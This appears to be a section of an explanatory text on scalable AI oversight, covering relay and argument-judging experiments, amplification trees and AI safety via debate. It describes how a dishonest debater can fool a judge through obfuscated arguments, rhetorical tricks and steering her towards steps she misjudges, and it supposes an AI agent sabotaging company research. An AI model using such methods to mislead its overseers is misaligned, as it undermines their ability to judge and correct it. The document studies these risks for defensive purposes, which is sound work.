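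### Programming in relays

Ought's researchers and others tested on people the assumption that many short judgements can do the work of one long deliberation. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in late 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

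The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Individuals might have solved most of the problems in that time. The comparison is rough because some problems got far more time than others and the players had little practice at working this way.

Forty-one people worked on one problem in turn, for almost seven hours in total, and none of them found the mistake, which was in a single line of code. One player sometimes needed the whole ten minutes just to read the problem and the notes, which could run to ten pages. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that required no knowledge of the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. So the work went well once somebody had split off a self-contained piece, but finding such a piece often took longer than a player had.

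A relay is also a harsher test than a tree, because each person in a relay takes on the whole problem instead of a single question.

### Judging arguments from fragments

Ought (2020) tested trees more directly, with claims about film reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported it with smaller claims, and those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step at a time. If they found any step unconvincing, the whole claim counted as false.

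| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges rarely accepted a false claim but rejected most of the true ones. A judge who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so the gain from the longer arguments was modest. The real gain may be even smaller, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a convincing step after seeing the results. With other cut-offs, accuracy for the longer arguments fell as low as 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

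With a less strict cut-off, the judges accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, they hadn't noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The supporting points showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad people could see it, but none showed that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

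In another case, the quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for a group of activists, which fitted the false claim that they were at high school. Other details scattered through the review showed that they were older. The experimenters hid the full text to imitate a case too large for any single reader, but a typical review of this kind is about 5,000 characters long, and one person could read it in about four minutes. An overseer with that much time should read a document of that length in full.

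### When understanding needs one mind

One critic of amplification asked how workers who each work for only one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires calculus to understand. Suppose each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. She can leave notes about calculus for the next worker, who also starts with only arithmetic and will spend her day learning enough to read them.

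The group might still produce the method by following written rules, just as people could carry out a computer program by hand without knowing what it was for. But we want human judgement in the system so that somebody will object to a harmful plan, and a worker who can't follow the plan won't know to object.

Supporters point out that companies routinely do things no employee could do alone, but employees have years of training and usually know what their project is for. Even then, divided knowledge causes trouble. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know the business may write a worse contract than one person who knows both, because neither can tell which of the other's facts matter.

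The objection is somewhat weaker than when critics first made it, because a modern language model begins every 15-minute task already knowing calculus and much else that would take a person years to learn. But it doesn't begin with an understanding of the particular case, such as how an agent's 27-hour project fits together. Short judgements may be enough if a good summary can convey that in a few minutes. But if it takes hours of reading to see what matters, every worker in the tree will run out of time, like the programmer who spent her ten minutes on the notes.

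### Debate as a way to save the judge's time

Debate saves a human judge time by letting each AI agent's opponent choose what the judge looks at. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue for different answers in short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent learns to win.

In the tree described above, the agent defending an answer would state ten sub-answers. Its opponent would pick the one that looked weakest, the defender would support that one with ten more, and they would continue this way to the bottom of the tree. The judge would then rule on a single question, which would take her 15 minutes, compared with 2,800 hours for the whole tree. A wrong answer at the top must rest on a wrong answer somewhere below it, so a good opponent can lead the judge to the mistake.

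The theory behind this comes from the study of which problems computers can solve. To prove directly that White can force a win from a chess position, you would need a reply to everything Black might do. But if two perfect players play the game out, a spectator only has to see who wins. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Without debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose answers have a proof short enough for her to check.

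The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a simple program as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose which pixels it saw.

The original theory of debate assumed perfect debaters, which don't exist, and could require the honest debater to do an astronomical amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) set out rules under which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. The rules also cover AI systems whose behaviour is partly random.

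Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down every step of a calculation. The other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If the calculation has s steps, she needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits,

where a bit is a single yes or no. For about a billion steps this comes to 33 bits, of which 30 tell her which step Bob has chosen and three let her check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more bit.

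The formula assumes a judge who never misjudges a step. A human judge who is wrong about 5% of steps would get some debates wrong, and a dishonest debater could fool her more than 5% of the time by steering her towards the kinds of step she usually misjudges. Bob must also be able to find Alice's mistake, which may be impossible in practice.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, the dishonest side could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge had no good way to tell the two situations apart. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments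 problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with a number hundreds of digits long, known to be the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some value X and none above it, so it has none at all. At least one of those claims must be false, but nobody can say which without finding a factor, and that is far beyond today's computers. They don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because it looks so different from an honest proof. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

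Checking steps at random helps little. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who examines 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking those 100 steps would take her 25 hours at 15 minutes each.

Honest arguments become this long because experts don't reason in steps that a layperson can check. An engineer who has seen hundreds of similar designs may see at a glance that one is unsafe. To convince someone without that experience, she would have to spell out everything behind her intuition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI, whose reasoning may be short even when the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to write out.

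Barnes and Christiano think that the problem limits amplification as well as debate, and that many important decisions have no supporting argument short or robust enough to check in this way. If they are right, judges will still need to study some cases at length, even with better tools for navigating an argument.

Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, deals with part of the problem. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice's argument has a hidden flaw that she can't find herself, she can't tell which of Bob's estimates are wrong either, so on average she gains almost nothing by lying. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as his estimates are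 suitably doubtful.

However, the guarantee that Alice can win when she is honest holds only if her argument does not depend on tiny changes in Bob's estimates. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps that must all be right. If each is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely. A difference of less than one percentage point per step changes whether the conclusion is likely, so the protocol may be unable to confirm this argument even if it is sound. Arguments with many independent pieces of evidence are less vulnerable to this problem, but nobody knows how many important questions have such arguments. The protocol also assumes that Alice and Bob are about equally capable.

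### People judging debates

Early experiments with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and her colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each of a set of questions about long texts. Readers who had not studied the whole text were no better at choosing the right answer after seeing the arguments. Adding a round of counter-arguments didn't help either.

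Later experiments let the debate run longer and were more successful. In 2023 Julian Michael and his colleagues recruited skilled human debaters to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were then right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

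All these questions had answers in a text that the debaters could quote. A judge can rely on a quotation more easily than on an expert's intuition, so the results are weak evidence about the long technical arguments that Barnes and Christiano's judges could not resolve. In 2025 Salman Rahman and his colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which are closer to real disputes. People judged these claims more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after talking to one. The benefit was greater for people who already held mainstream views than for sceptics.

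The latest experiment shows that style can sway a verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to solve a minor crime by reading a debate between two language models. Each participant read six speeches, one at a time, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway the reader by repeating its first claim to fix it in the reader's mind, writing at greater length, using needless jargon or including a logical fallacy. The evidence in the story stayed the same.

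The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Each of the four seemed to help the side using it, though there were too few participants to be sure about any one. If judges would otherwise pick the right suspect 80% of the time, a shift of that size would lower their accuracy to about 71% when only the dishonest side used a trick and raise it to about 89% when only the honest side did.

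Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick would probably work less well than the ones they tested. But training a debater would also select for effective tricks, since the debater learns to repeat whatever wins. The exercise was expected to take participants about 15 minutes. The researchers did not vary the time, so it is unclear whether judges who had an hour would have recognized the tricks or only found more reasons to believe them.

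Even if judges usually decide debates correctly, that is only part of a case for trusting an AI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company would have to show that the agent has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the agent stays honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some mistakes. Hidden flaws and biased judges threaten the claim that good debaters are honest. The last condition rules out actions where even one mistake is unacceptable, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records.

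### Bias among people who never meet

The people in an amplification tree never talk to each other, which removes some causes of group polarization. Nobody shifts her opinion to impress the others or hardens it by repeating it in a meeting. Each person also works for only 15 minutes, so she has little time to talk herself into a more extreme view, although Tesser's students became more extreme in 90 seconds.

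Those students did so when they had only four adjectives and filled in the rest. A person judging one question in a tree is in a similar position, because she sees only that question and a few lines of evidence. Smaller pieces make each judgement quicker, but she has to fill in more herself. Ought's judges seem to have given the arguments the benefit of the doubt. On average, they rated most steps as more likely true than false, even when the claim was false.

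The questions people ask can also make the tree one-sided. Suppose the person at the top likes an agent's plan and asks eight questions about its benefits and two about its risks. Four fifths of the tree, nearly 9,000 people, will then look for benefits. As on a panel of like-minded people, she will receive a long list of good reasons to approve, and all of them may be true. She could avoid this by making half of her questions ask for reasons to refuse. In a debate she wouldn't need to ask, because an opponent is rewarded for finding those reasons.

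If the tree consists of copies of one person or one model, the copies share the same biases, and adding more of them won't average these out, as the error formula for adding overseers implies. A tree can even magnify a bias. Suppose that everyone understates risks by 10%, and that each person does this to the estimate they receive from the level below. After five levels, the person at the top will see only 59% of the true risk, whereas one person estimating it alone would have understated it by only 10%.

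Persuasive mistakes are another danger. Among 10,000 people at the bottom, a few will produce wrong answers that sound urgent or clever. The people above them can pass on only a few hundred words, and they are more likely to include striking claims, even if nobody intends to mislead. A larger tree creates more chances for a very convincing mistake to reach the top.

An organisation could reduce these risks by using different people, or models from different developers, for different branches. It could also send the same question to two branches and examine the cases where they disagree.

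### When models stand in for people

Staffing the whole tree with people would cost too much, so models would give most of the answers. A developer could instead skip the tree and let one model reason for much longer. Whether that works depends on how the model's accuracy changes with more reasoning.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning sometimes makes models less accurate. It did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers built tasks designed to expose problems, such as very simple counting questions surrounded by irrelevant figures. On some of these, accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer, because they began to use the irrelevant details. The result resembles what happens to people who keep thinking without new evidence, though the causes may be different. Because the researchers chose tasks likely to cause trouble, the result does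 not show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary work.

Training can change how longer reasoning affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer, and a model trained in the usual way, with rewards for right answers, did not clearly benefit from longer reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised accuracy to 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or about 30 words, so the best amount of reasoning for this task was very small.

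Public models have reached 27-hour time horizons, so long work does not always make them less accurate. But the tasks used to measure those horizons have answers that a program can check, and the models can run their code and correct their mistakes. A model that has to judge whether a plan is wise gets no such feedback, so it is more likely to behave like the models that reasoned themselves into mistakes.

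The strongest reason to use a tree instead of one long run may therefore be that people can inspect it. Every question and answer in the tree is short enough to read in a few minutes. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 11,111 answers are wrong, an overseer would have to check 299 at random and find no mistakes. At 15 minutes each, this would take her 75 hours, and as many as 111 wrong answers could remain. A second model could point her to the few answers most likely to be wrong, as an opponent does in a debate. She could check those in an hour, provided the second model can find the mistakes and has no incentive to hide them.
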